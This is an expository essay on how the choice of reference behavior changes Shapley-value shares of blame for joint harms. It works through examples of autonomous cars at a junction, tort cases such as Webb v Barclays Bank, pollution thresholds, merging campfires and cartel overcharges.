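# Choosing the reference behavior for contributors when blame for a joint harm is divided

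## How a harm game divides blame, and where the reference behavior enters

Many harms have more than one source, as when several factories poison the same river or a surgeon makes a road injury worse. Courts, economists and computer scientists need some way to divide the blame for such a harm among the people, firms or machines whose conduct produced it (the contributors). One family of methods comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups of players can bring about together and how to divide the result. These methods compare what happened with what would have happened if some contributors had behaved differently.

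Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give a small example. Two autonomous vehicles approach an uncontrolled junction in snow, car 1 heading west and car 2 heading north. Each can brake, which would delay it, or keep going. Neither brakes, and they crash. There would have been no crash if either car had stopped, but car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 even if it had braked, and car 2 with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The problem is how to divide the blame for the crash between the two cars.

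### The harm game

The method starts with a table that lists every possible group of contributors, including the empty group and the full group. For each group S, the table gives a number v(S), which is the harm that occurs when the members of S do what they actually did and each other contributor follows their reference behavior. The rule that produces these numbers is the harm game. The list of reference behaviors, one for each contributor, is the reference profile.

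In symbols, let a be the list of what the contributors actually did, r the reference profile, and H the harm that results from any given combination of conduct. Then

v(S) = H(a for members of S, r for everyone else).

When chance plays a part, as on the icy road, H is the probability of the harm or its expected size. The most important values in the table are those for the full group and the empty group. The full group's value, v(N), is the actual harm, which is 1 for the two cars because a crash is certain when neither brakes. The empty group's value, v(∅), is the harm that would occur if everyone followed the reference profile. The difference, v(N) − v(∅), is the attributable harm, which is the amount to be divided.

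That subtraction is easy to overlook because many legal examples have no harm in the reference case. Mu and Najib illustrate it with a vehicle at a T-junction. Turning left will certainly make the vehicle late, and turning right will make it late with probability 0.2. If the vehicle turns left and the reference is turning right, the attributable harm is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is not attributed to anyone.

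Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, applied this construction to tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for wrongs. They call it a "liability game" and v(S) the "potential damage" of a group. One real case they discuss, *Webb v Barclays Bank*, illustrates the division well because the English Court of Appeal valued each stage of the harm separately. Mrs. Webb had a leg weakened by childhood polio. In 1994 she tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. The hospital that treated her then negligently advised an above-knee amputation that she did not need, and she accepted the advice. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008, for a total of £165,953.

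In the table for this case, the harm is zero if neither party is negligent and £53,945 if only the bank is. It is also zero if only the hospital is negligent, because without the fall she would never have been treated. If both are negligent, the harm is £165,953.

### Averaging over orders

Suppose everyone begins at the reference behavior and the contributors switch to their actual conduct one at a time. Each contributor is blamed for the harm their switch adds, which may be zero. Two contributors can switch in two possible orders.

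If the bank switches first, the harm rises from zero to £53,945, and the bank bears that amount. When the hospital then switches, the harm rises to £165,953, and the hospital bears the extra £112,008. If the hospital switches first, the harm stays at zero because no patient arrives to receive its doctors' bad advice. When the bank then switches, the harm rises to £165,953, and the bank bears all of it.

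| Order of switching | Bank adds | Hospital adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, then hospital | £53,945 | £112,008 |
| Hospital, then bank | £165,953 | £0 |
| Average | £109,949 | £56,004 |

The bottom row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It averages over both orders because either one alone would favor the party in the better position. The orders don't represent the actual sequence of events, in which Mrs. Webb fell before anyone advised amputation. In this case, the bank bears all of the harm from the fall and half of the harm from the amputation, because the amputation would not have happened without both parties' actions.

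For n contributors the share of contributor i is

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S have switched before i does: they can come in |S|! different orders, those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether. With three contributors, i switches first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, and each of the other two is the one ahead of it half of the time, so those groups get a weight of 1/6 each.

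The formula measures how much difference each contributor makes, which need not match the size of their conduct. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) applies it to voting power in a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties hold 48 seats each and four parties hold one each. Each one-seat party gets a tenth of the power because it so often supplies the vote that completes a majority.

### What the axioms require

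The usual defense of averaging with equal weight on every order is a theorem. Shapley listed four requirements for a rule of division and proved that only one rule meets them all. For harm games, the requirements are as follows.

The shares must sum to the attributable harm, v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley value meets this requirement because each contributor's share is the average of what they add to the harm across all orders, and the additions in every order total v(N) − v(∅).

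Two contributors that add the same amount of harm to every group must get equal shares. A contributor that adds no harm to any group it joins must get a share of zero. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American summary of the law that Ferey and Dehez draw on, has an example of the second rule. A parks dangerously, and B drives negligently into A's car. While B stands in the road looking at the damage, C hits him. C's driving adds nothing to the damage to B's car under any order, so C's share of that damage is zero, although C clearly has a share in B's injuries.

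The fourth requirement, additivity, says that if a court divides the damage to B's car and B's injuries separately, each party's two shares must add up to what it would owe if the court divided the total. Serrano thinks this requirement has the least moral content of the four and calls it a mathematical convenience. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same rule follows if additivity and the zero-share requirement are replaced with the requirement that a contributor's share depend only on its own additions.

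*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes another rule, "average participation", and proves that it never over-blames anyone, but its shares need not sum to the total. Ferey and Dehez compare the Shapley value with three older rules for harms that happen in sequence. Of the four, only the Shapley value makes a late wrongdoer's payment independent of the damage that earlier wrongdoers had already done, which seems a real advantage in court.

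But these arguments all take the table of numbers v(S) as given, and the axioms constrain only how the shares are calculated from it. Even the requirement about equal contributors depends on the table, because two cars that did exactly the same thing may add equal amounts under one reference profile and unequal amounts under another.

### What is everyone else doing?

The entry for car 1 alone, v({1}), has no value until we specify what car 2 does or that it is absent. In each case below, car 1 drives on without braking, as it actually did. If car 2 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6, so v({1}) is 0.6. If car 2 is not on the road, the two cars cannot collide, so v({1}) is 0. If cars at that junction typically do not brake, and car 2 does the same, the crash is certain and v({1}) is 1.

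Mu and Najib point out that the strategies of agents outside a group "are undefined" until someone adds an assumption. They assume that the outsiders act to make the harm as unlikely as possible. Other writers don't discuss this problem. Ferey and Dehez, for example, describe potential damage in one place as what a group would have caused "without the intervention of the others", and in another as the damage if the others had not acted wrongfully. These descriptions are nearly equivalent for the bank but not for the hospital. A hospital that does not intervene leaves Mrs. Webb's injured leg untreated, whereas a hospital that does nothing wrong treats it competently. The court's £53,945 presumably fits the second description, and the figure under the first might well be higher.

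Game theorists faced the same problem long before anyone applied these games to harms. In an ordinary cooperative game, v(S) is the worth of a group S, meaning what its members can achieve by themselves. Serrano notes that the standard model assumes outsiders cannot prevent them from achieving it. This assumption fails when outsiders' conduct affects what the group can achieve. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, points out that one must then predict what the outsiders will do, that economists disagree about how, and that different predictions produce different games. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field, assumed the worst case, so their function sets a group's worth at the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do (*A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, 2019).

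In Chander's example of three identical countries that pollute a shared environment, the combined payoff of two cooperating countries depends heavily on how the third is assumed to behave. If the third country acts in its own interest, it emits 1/4 of a unit, and the pair's payoff is 1/4. Under the worst-case assumption, it emits without limit and the pair's payoff falls without limit, even though such emissions would ruin the third country too.

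A harm game differs in one respect. The members of S do not get to pick their best plan, because the game holds them to what they actually did. All of the freedom is on the other side, in what the contributors outside S are doing, and that is exactly what the reference profile settles. The literature offers six main candidates:

- Under the absence reference, the contributor is gone and nothing takes its place.
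- Under the usual-behavior reference, it does what it, or others like it, typically do.
- Under the replacement reference, someone or something else fills its role.
- Under the compliance reference, it does what a law, duty or other norm requires.
- Under the default-policy reference, it follows a course of action fixed in advance as the default, such as a clinical guideline.
- Under the best-alternative reference, it does whatever would have made the harm smallest.

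### Causal share, blame and liability

A harm game gives each contributor a causal share, which measures how much difference their conduct made relative to the reference behavior. Blame also depends on other things, particularly what the contributor knew or ought to have known. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner without knowing which one of them has the only rifle with live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has all the causal responsibility, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10. This measure still leaves out intentions, which Chockler and Halpern think a moral verdict needs. The Shapley formula can divide blame as well as harm. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assign a degree of blameworthiness to each group and then use the formula to split it among the members.

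Liability, meaning what a court can make someone pay, is a separate matter. In *Webb* the judges thought the hospital much more responsible for the amputation than the bank, so they assigned 75% of that part of the harm to the hospital and 25% to the bank instead of splitting it equally. This reduced the bank's final burden from £109,949 under the plain Shapley value to about £81,947. Mrs. Webb had already received the entire £165,953 from the bank, which then sought the hospital's share from the hospital. Many legal systems allow this under joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer and leaves the wrongdoers to settle the shares among themselves.

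## How the shares change when the reference changes

Changing the reference can move the shares much further than the judges in *Webb* did, even when the facts stay the same. The two cars at the icy junction are the easiest example because their shares follow a short formula.

### The two-car formula

Let q₁ and q₂ be the actual chances that car 1 and car 2 fail to stop, and let r₁ and r₂ be the chances if each follows its reference behavior. The cars crash only if both fail to stop, so the probability of a crash is one chance multiplied by the other. That fills in the whole harm game:

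- v(∅) = r₁r₂
- v({1}) = q₁r₂
- v({2}) = r₁q₂
- v({1, 2}) = q₁q₂

If car 1 switches first, car 2 is still at its reference, and car 1 adds q₁r₂ − r₁r₂ = (q₁ − r₁)r₂. If car 1 switches second, car 2 is already doing what it actually did, and car 1 adds (q₁ − r₁)q₂. Averaging the two orders gives

car 1's share = ½ (q₁ − r₁)(q₂ + r₂).

Car 2's share is ½ (q₂ − r₂)(q₁ + r₁), and the two shares sum to the attributable harm, q₁q₂ − r₁r₂. Neither car actually braked, so q₁ = q₂ = 1.

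| Reference profile | r₁ | r₂ | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car absent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both brake | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Car 2 has right of way, so only car 1 brakes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Car 1 has right of way, so only car 2 brakes | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Typical drivers, who brake nine times in ten | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

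Mu and Najib published only the values for the case where both brake, 0.64 and 0.24. The other rows are new calculations with the same formula. For typical drivers, car 1's chance of failing to stop is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and car 2's is 0.64 by the same reasoning.

Whether a car bears any blame depends on its own reference. If car 1 did what its reference prescribes, q₁ − r₁ is zero and so is its share, whatever car 2 did. This is why the car with the right of way has no share of the blame.

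The other car's reference only scales the share. With q₂ = 1, the factor ½ (q₂ + r₂) lies between a half and one, so car 2's reference can at most double car 1's share. The effect is still sizable, since car 1's share rises from 0.64 when car 2 should brake to 0.80 when car 2 has the right of way, even though car 1's reference is braking in both cases.

The total to attribute also changes with the reference. If car 1 has the right of way, the reference case has a 0.6 chance of a crash, because car 2 might brake and still slide into the junction. That leaves 0.4 to attribute, all of it to car 2.

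Changing the reference can even make shares negative. Suppose both cars brake, which leaves a crash probability of 0.12. If the reference is braking, both shares are zero, as Mu and Najib report. If the reference is absence, each car's share is 0.06. If the reference is typical drivers, who sometimes don't brake, the shares are about −0.05 and −0.01, because both cars did slightly better than usual.

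### Does this undermine the uniqueness theorem?

People who explain the predictions of machine-learning models face the same difficulty. They use the Shapley value to divide a prediction among the model's inputs, so they must decide what it means for an input to be missing. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that different decisions give very different divisions, which they say makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". Their remedy, Baseline Shapley, replaces each missing input with its value in a fixed baseline. A harm game with a fixed reference profile is constructed in the same way. "Meaningless" seems too strong for harm games, since the uniqueness result still settles the division once the profile is fixed.

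The row for typical drivers also depends on a second choice, to treat the two drivers as independent. Suppose instead that both respond to the same road conditions, so that both brake nine times in ten and neither brakes the tenth time. If we draw car 2's reference behavior from that pattern without regard to what car 1 did, the shares change only slightly, to 0.58 and 0.22. But if we use what car 2 typically does *when car 1 keeps going*, car 2 keeps going too, so v({1}) and v({2}) are both 1, and each car's share is 0.40.

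Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call these the interventional and conditional versions and note that they agree only when the inputs are independent. The interventional version seems right for dividing blame, because car 1's failure to brake is evidence about what car 2 did but doesn't make car 2 keep going.

### Harms that add up, and harms that either contributor could cause alone

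The two-car formula depends on a crash needing two cars, but some harms involve no such interaction. Suppose two firms dump drums of waste and each drum costs £1,000 to clear. A firm that dumps five drums when its reference is two bears £3,000, whichever firm is switched first. The other firm's reference doesn't affect this share. Whenever harm is additive in this way, a contributor's share is the harm from its own actual conduct minus the harm from its own reference behavior.

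Pollution often does more damage per unit as the total rises. Lando and Schweizer (2021) give an example in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25, while the law allows each firm 10. The harm is the square of total emissions, here 40² = 1,600.

With zero emissions as the reference, A adds 225 to the harm if it switches first and 975 if it switches second. Its share is the average, 600, and B's is 1,000. With permitted emissions as the reference, 400 of the harm is assigned to nobody, and the shares of the rest are 300 for A and 900 for B. A's part of the divided harm falls from 37.5% to 25% because the permit covers two thirds of A's emissions but only two fifths of B's.

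Here too, A's share depends on B's reference. If A's reference stays at 10 and B's drops to zero, A's share falls from 300 to 250, because A's five extra units add less harm when A switches first.

A third pattern appears when either contributor would have been enough to cause the harm alone. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) takes an example of this overdetermination from the *Restatement*. Rosaria and Vincenzo camp separately in a dry forest, and each leaves a campfire burning. The fires escape, merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the law's usual "but-for" test, a person's wrong counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test would clear both campers, because the lodge would still have burned if only one of them had acted differently. Ferey and Dehez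 answer that a contributor can be unnecessary to a harm and still have contributed to it.

Let q₁ and q₂ now be the actual chances that each fire reaches the lodge, and r₁ and r₂ the chances under the references. The lodge survives only if neither fire reaches it, so the harm is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Rosaria adds (q₁ − r₁)(1 − r₂) if she switches first and (q₁ − r₁)(1 − q₂) if she switches second. Her share is therefore

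½ (q₁ − r₁)(2 − q₂ − r₂).

If the reference for each camper is to put the fire out, r₁ = r₂ = 0 and each bears half. If Vincenzo's reference were more lenient and left a 0.4 chance that his fire would reach the lodge, his share would drop to 0.3. Rosaria's share would also drop to 0.3, although her conduct and her own reference are unchanged. When both fires were certain to reach the lodge, the two shares are equal under every reference profile, so a more lenient reference for one camper reduces both shares by the same amount.

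The effect was the opposite in the crash, where a more lenient reference for car 2 made car 1's share larger. Whether a more lenient reference for one contributor increases or reduces another's share depends on whether the first contributor's conduct was needed for the harm or made the other's conduct redundant.

### Three plants and a threshold

Some harms occur only when a total reaches a threshold. Suppose three plants discharge 4, 3 and 3 units into a lake, and all the fish die, a harm of size 1, if the total is 8 or more. The actual total is 10, so the fish die.

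| Reference emissions | Total at the reference | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a reference of zero, no two plants reach 8 between them, so the fish die only when the last of the three switches. Each plant is last in a third of the orders, so each bears a third of the blame. Plant 1's extra unit does not give it a larger share.

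The reference can also be the emissions that a permit allows. If the permits are 1, 3 and 3, plants 2 and 3 complied. Plant 1's switch from 1 to 4 raises the total from 7 to 10, so it bears all the blame. If the permits are 4, 1 and 1, only plant 1 complied. Either of the other plants can raise the total from 6 to 8 by itself, so whichever switches first adds the whole harm, and each bears half the blame.

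Permits of 3, 3 and 3 allow 9 units, and the lake can take less than 8, so the fish would have died even if every plant had complied. With the permits as the reference, there is therefore no blame to divide, even though plant 1 exceeded its permit. The obvious culprit is the regulator that issued the permits, but it is not one of the contributors in this game.

These results are also sensitive to small changes in the permits. If plant 1's permit is 2 instead of 1 and the other permits stay at 3, the permitted total rises from 7 to 8 and plant 1's share of the blame drops from all to none.

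Whether a harm is overdetermined also depends on the reference, although lawyers tend to treat overdetermination as a fact about the case alone. If the reference is zero emissions, every plant was necessary, because removing any one of them would have brought the total to 7 or less. No plant was necessary relative to permits of 4, 1 and 1, because if plant 2 alone had kept to its permit, the total would still have been 8.

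### Starting from the reference or from what happened

So far, every contributor has started at the reference behavior and switched to their actual conduct. An investigator might find it more natural to start from what happened, switch contributors back to the reference one at a time, and assign each the harm removed by that switch.

The Shapley value is the same whether contributors switch from their reference to their actual conduct or back. In any order of switching back, when car 1 returns to its reference, the contributors after it are still at their actual conduct. The harm it removes therefore equals the harm it would add if contributors switched from reference to actual conduct in the reverse order. Because the Shapley value averages over every order, including each one's reverse, both directions give the same average.

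With braking as the reference, car 1 removes 0.80 if it returns to braking before car 2 does, and 0.48 if it returns after. The average is 0.64, as before. The argument needs a fixed reference profile, meaning that each contributor's reference behavior stays the same no matter who else has switched, so that both directions pass through the same combinations of conduct.

Game theorists call the reversed game the dual. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) defines it as v(N) − v(N without S), which in a harm game is the harm S would remove by returning to the reference while everyone else carried on. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) studies the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1, as in the lake example. In a vote, the original game lists the groups that can pass a proposal, and the dual lists the groups that can block one. The standard index of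 voting power, which is the Shapley value of such a game, gives each player the same power in both. With zero emissions as the reference, it takes emissions from all three plants to kill the fish, and any one plant can save the fish by stopping its emissions. Each plant's share is a third in both games.

In Mu and Najib's example, the two cars' shares of the crash are 0.64 and 0.24 when neither brakes. They also apply their formula to the case where both cars brake and pass safely, and get the same shares for the safe passage. The reference behavior in this second calculation is that neither car brakes, which is the actual behavior in the first.

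Two recent methods for software agents work in opposite directions. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from a baseline where experts have replaced every action with a safe one, then puts the actual actions back. *Agents that Matter* (2026) starts from the agents as they are and intervenes on groups of them. This difference in direction is not a problem by itself.

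When conduct varies by degrees, as speed and emissions do, the shares can also be calculated by moving all contributors gradually and together from the reference to their actual conduct. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes this variant, the Aumann–Shapley value, and points out that different routes between the same two endpoints give different shares. On a straight route, the shares for the two cars and for Lando and Schweizer's two firms are the same as above, though they would generally differ if the harm depended on crossing a threshold.

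### Why changing one contributor at a time is different

A common shortcut is to change only one contributor's behavior and keep the others fixed. Here the starting point matters a great deal. With braking as the reference, the two cars' shares are as follows.

| Method | Car 1 | Car 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from what happened, return one car to braking | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Start with both braking, switch one car to not braking | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
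| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

The shares do not add up to the attributable harm of 0.88 under either shortcut. Starting from what happened counts twice the part of the harm that needs both cars, and starting from the reference leaves that part out. The errors are reversed for the campfires, where starting from what happened assigns zero to each camper and starting from the reference assigns each the loss of the whole lodge.

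The but-for test starts from what happened. Lando and Schweizer distinguish two forms of it, one that compares the firm with a firm that took due care and one that compares it with a firm that did not carry on the activity. In their example, the due-care form gives 375 for A and 975 for B, a total of 1,350 when only 1,200 is attributable. The no-activity form gives 975 for A and 1,375 for B, a total of 2,350 when the actual harm is 1,600. They add that courts mostly use the due-care form but may use the other when nobody can establish what due care would have prevented. The reference can therefore change because evidence is missing, even if no one has argued for the change.

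*Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) uses a simple climate model to divide the warming since the early industrial period among countries. Its reference for each country is no human emissions from that country. Warming from carbon dioxide is close to proportional to cumulative emissions, so the harm is nearly additive, and removing a country's emissions from today's atmosphere gives about the same result as adding them to a clean one. But each extra ton of methane warms less when there is already more methane in the air, so a country's methane looks less harmful when it is removed from today's atmosphere than when it is added to a clean one.

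In one run of the model, the Shapley values of all countries and of international transport sum to 0.734°C. Removing each one alone accounts for a total of 0.718°C, and adding each one alone to a world without the others gives 0.757°C. In the main results, removal leaves about 3% of the warming unallocated, which Wheatley equates to about 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide, far more than most countries have ever emitted. The average of the removal and addition results equals the Shapley value exactly when there are only two groups of countries, and comes close when there are more. For Brazil, the average is 0.0260°C and the Shapley value is 0.0254°C.

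The error can also go in the opposite direction. A referee of *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon* (Burke and colleagues, 2026) objected that evaluating countries one by one, with the rest held fixed, could vastly overstate the total. The referee was concerned about economic damage that grows faster as temperatures rise, which puts the countries in the same position as Lando and Schweizer's firms.

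### Reporting a range

If several references are defensible, it is most honest to calculate the shares under each and publish them all. Researchers who explain machine-learning models have begun to ask for something like this. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind an attribution, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on networks that solve physical equations, advises reporting the baseline with every result. In its tests, changing the baseline drastically changed the attributions for a single case but hardly affected the scores for how faithfully the attributions reflected the network, which suggests that better measurement won't settle the choice of baseline.

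*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares three baselines on four simple functions and finds that each is plausible in some circumstances, but that they are "far from interchangeable". *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) offers an example of how to report such differences in its audit of how a language model chooses between flights in a simulated survey. The words describing the flights have a median share of 19.1% of the total influence when underscores replace the missing words, and 24.6% when nothing replaces them. The paper also reports how often individual shares keep their sign and how closely their ranking stays the same, because a single summary figure can hide changes in the individual shares.

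Across all five references, car 1's share ranges from 0 to 0.80 and car 2's from 0 to 0.50. If no rule gave either car the right of way, only three of the five references remain. Car 1 then bears between 0.50 and 0.64, car 2 bears between 0.23 and 0.50, and car 1 never bears less than car 2, whichever of the three is correct. If the parties dispute the right of way, the wide range across all five references shows that the shares depend almost entirely on how that dispute is resolved.

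Reporting whole rows is better than reporting a separate range for each contributor. The two contributors' highest shares across the five references, 0.80 and 0.50, add up to more than the entire harm, and no single reference produces both.

Averaging the rows is reasonable only when the uncertainty is about facts. If each car is equally likely to have had the right of way, the expected shares are 0.40 and 0.20, because the Shapley value of an average of two games is the average of their Shapley values. Whether to compare a driver with an absent car or with a careful driver is not a factual question of that kind, and averaging the answers would give shares that match neither comparison.

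## Absence as the reference

Absence is the simplest of the six references and the closest to ordinary cooperative games, where players outside a group take no part in what it produces.

### Potential and additional damage

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied the idea to legal damages by defining two quantities for every group of contributors. A group's potential damage is what its members would have caused if the others had not participated, which is v(S) with absence as the reference. Its additional damage is the total damage minus the potential damage of everyone else. Under Dehez and Ferey's limits, a court should order a group to pay at least its potential damage and at most its additional damage.

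In *Webb*, the bank's potential damage is the £53,945 from the fall, if we accept the court's figure. Its additional damage is the whole £165,953, because there would have been no amputation without the fall. The hospital's limits are zero and £112,008. Many divisions fall within these limits, including the one the judges chose. With two contributors and no harm in the reference case, each contributor's Shapley value is always halfway between its limits.

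The limits can be much stricter with three contributors. Ferey and Dehez imagine three firms that poison a salmon pond, where the fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. No firm could have killed the fish alone, so each firm's potential damage is zero. Firm 1's additional damage is the value of all the fish, because firms 2 and 3 pour in only 60 units between them. Firm 2's additional damage is zero, because firms 1 and 3 would have killed the fish without it, and the same is true of firm 3. The only division within these limits makes firm 1 pay for everything. The Shapley value charges firm 1 two thirds and the other firms a sixth each.

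Ferey and Dehez prefer the Shapley shares here and say that charging firm 1 for everything "could hardly be considered fair". This is hard to reconcile with the upper limit, which they defend elsewhere as a basic principle of justice. I think the upper limit seems the right one of the two to give up. It applies the but-for test to one firm at a time, so firms 2 and 3 each avoid liability because the other's involvement would have led to the same harm.

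### The merging fires

The limits contradict each other in the case of Rosaria and Vincenzo's campfires. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, so each camper's potential damage is the lodge's full value, D, and their additional damage is zero. A court would have to charge each of them at least D and at most zero. Ferey and Dehez accept that no division can satisfy both limits.

The but-for test clears both campers because it counts only the damage each one adds after the other has switched. The Shapley value assigns each camper half of D because it also counts the order in which that camper switches first.

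Asbestos cases can have the same pattern with many more contributors. Ferey and Dehez quote an example from the legal scholar Michael Green in which 100 units of exposure cause lung cancer and 21 companies each supplied 5. Without any one company, the total is still 100, so the but-for test clears all 21. Under the Shapley value, each company's share is 1/21. Green also asks about a further company that supplied only a tenth of a dose. Its share would be zero, because the other exposures come in fives and so small an addition never raises a group's total from below 100 to 100. If the other exposures were less regular, the addition could sometimes do so, and the company would then have a share.

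### Charging for lawful conduct

Taking absence as the reference removes everything a contributor did, including what it was entitled to do. The two firms in Lando and Schweizer therefore had more harm to share when the reference was zero emissions than when it was permitted emissions.

Cases about defective products show the same problem. In *Hillrichs v. Avco*, a man lost his fingers in a corn harvester that had no emergency stop. If we remove the manufacturer, there is no harvester and presumably no injury, but the court let the jury estimate how much of the injury an emergency stop would have prevented.

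*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of responsibility, which requires that a person was at fault in acting, that the act caused the harm, and that the faulty aspect of the act was relevant to its causing the harm. Using absence as the reference cannot test the last condition, because it removes the whole act and not just its faulty aspect.

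Absence can also assign a share to someone who did nothing wrong. Ferey and Dehez describe a railway bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. A train weighing 10 units crosses it after three people have carelessly left weights of 6, 3 and 3 units there. If only these three people are contributors, their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the train operator is also a contributor, it bears 7/12 of the harm, because the bridge would have held the other weights without the train. The three people then bear only 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. These shares are new calculations. Running a train over a railway bridge is lawful, but the absence reference treats the train like any other weight.

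### Removing someone who held the harm back

Some contributors both do harm and prevent it. Suppose that without any treatment Mrs. Webb would have been worse off than she was after the amputation, with damage of £200,000. The hospital adds nothing if it switches first and reduces the harm by £34,047 if it switches second, so its share is the average, about −£17,024. The bank's share is £182,977. The bank would owe more than the entire actual damage of £165,953, and the hospital would have a credit despite its negligent advice. Comparing the hospital with no hospital rewards it for ordinary care it had a duty to provide anyway.

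Contributors can also cancel each other out. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, a force of 10 in either direction is enough to destroy a parked car. A pushes with a force of 5, B pushes the same way with 20, and C pushes the other way with 15. The net force is 10, so the car is destroyed. Without A, the net force would be only 5, and the car would survive. If only B or only C were absent, the car would still be destroyed. Under the but-for test, therefore, only A is to blame, despite using the least force, whereas the Shapley value gives each of the three a third of the blame.

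Ferey and Dehez exclude one type of case in which a second wrong reduces the total damages. One wrongdoer makes the victim ill, another kills the victim, and the law awards less for death than for illness. If the awards were £100,000 for illness and £60,000 for death, the first wrongdoer would bear £50,000 and the killer £10,000. I doubt any court would accept that division.

### When nobody can say what absence would have been like

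Harms that happen in sequence need only one figure per contributor, the damage added at that stage. Other harms need a figure for every group of contributors, and 21 asbestos companies form more than two million groups. Ferey and Dehez suggest estimating the figures for asbestos with epidemiological models, which relate the length of exposure to the probability of disease. Each figure is then an expected damage.

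For cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, the meaning of "absent" is unclear, and more data will not help. European Union law makes the members of a cartel jointly and severally liable and divides the final bill among them according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". Napel and Welter propose dividing it by the Shapley value, which requires working out what prices would have been if some members had stayed out.

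Napel and Welter (2021), in *Simple Voting Games and Cartel Damage Proportioning*, analyze a market with three firms. Products 1 and 2 are close substitutes, and product 3 is a more distant one. Product 1 costs 44.7 under competition and 82.2 under the cartel, an overcharge of about 37.5 per unit.

If we take absence literally and remove firm 3 from the market, firms 1 and 2 face less competition. The same cost and demand equations then give a price of about 47.0 for product 1 without any agreement (a new calculation), because firm 3's presence was holding the price down. If we remove firm 1, product 1 does not exist and has no price to compare.

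### A firm outside the cartel is still in the market

Napel and Welter therefore remove a firm from the agreement but leave it in the market. An outside firm complies with antitrust law and sets its most profitable price given what the others charge. The firms still in the cartel anticipate this response when they maximize their joint profit. The value of a partial cartel is the amount by which it would raise the price above the competitive level. A single firm cannot collude, so its value is zero. Two-firm cartels split the damage equally, however different the firms are in size.

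| Firms in the cartel | Rise in price of product 1 | Rise in price of product 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 28.20 | 3.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| All three | 37.49 | 12.20 |

For the overcharge on product 1, the shares of firms 1, 2 and 3 are 46.0%, 44.7% and 9.3%. Firm 3's share is small because the other two could have caused most of the damage without it. Shares based on revenue during the cartel, as some lawyers suggest, would be 35.1% for firm 3 and only 18.9% for firm 1. For product 3, the shares are 35.5%, 37.2% and 27.3%, so firm 3, which sold the product, bears the smallest part of the overcharge on it.

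When n firms differ only in the products they sell, and costs and demand are linear, the seller's share lies between 1/n and a half. The share is near 1/n if the products are close substitutes, because the high price then depends on every firm taking part, and it approaches a half as the products become less alike.

This model is looser than the harm game defined earlier, in which each contributor has one actual behavior and one reference behavior. Here, firm 1 raises its price by 0.73 even when only firms 2 and 3 collude. In a cartel with firm 2 alone, it charges 72.9 instead of the 82.2 it actually charged. The model fixes only whether each firm colludes or competes, and prices follow from those choices. Fixing the prices themselves would defeat the purpose, because product 1 would cost 82.2 whenever firm 1 colluded and 44.7 whenever it competed. Firm 1 would then bear the whole overcharge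 on its product, and its partners would bear none.

The shares also depend on which partial cartels could have lasted. In a 2021 draft of the same paper, Napel and Welter allow an analyst to value an unstable partial cartel at zero. If firms 1 and 2 could not have kept a cartel together without firm 3, the 28.20 in the table becomes zero, and firm 3's share for product 1 rises from 9.3% to 34.4%.

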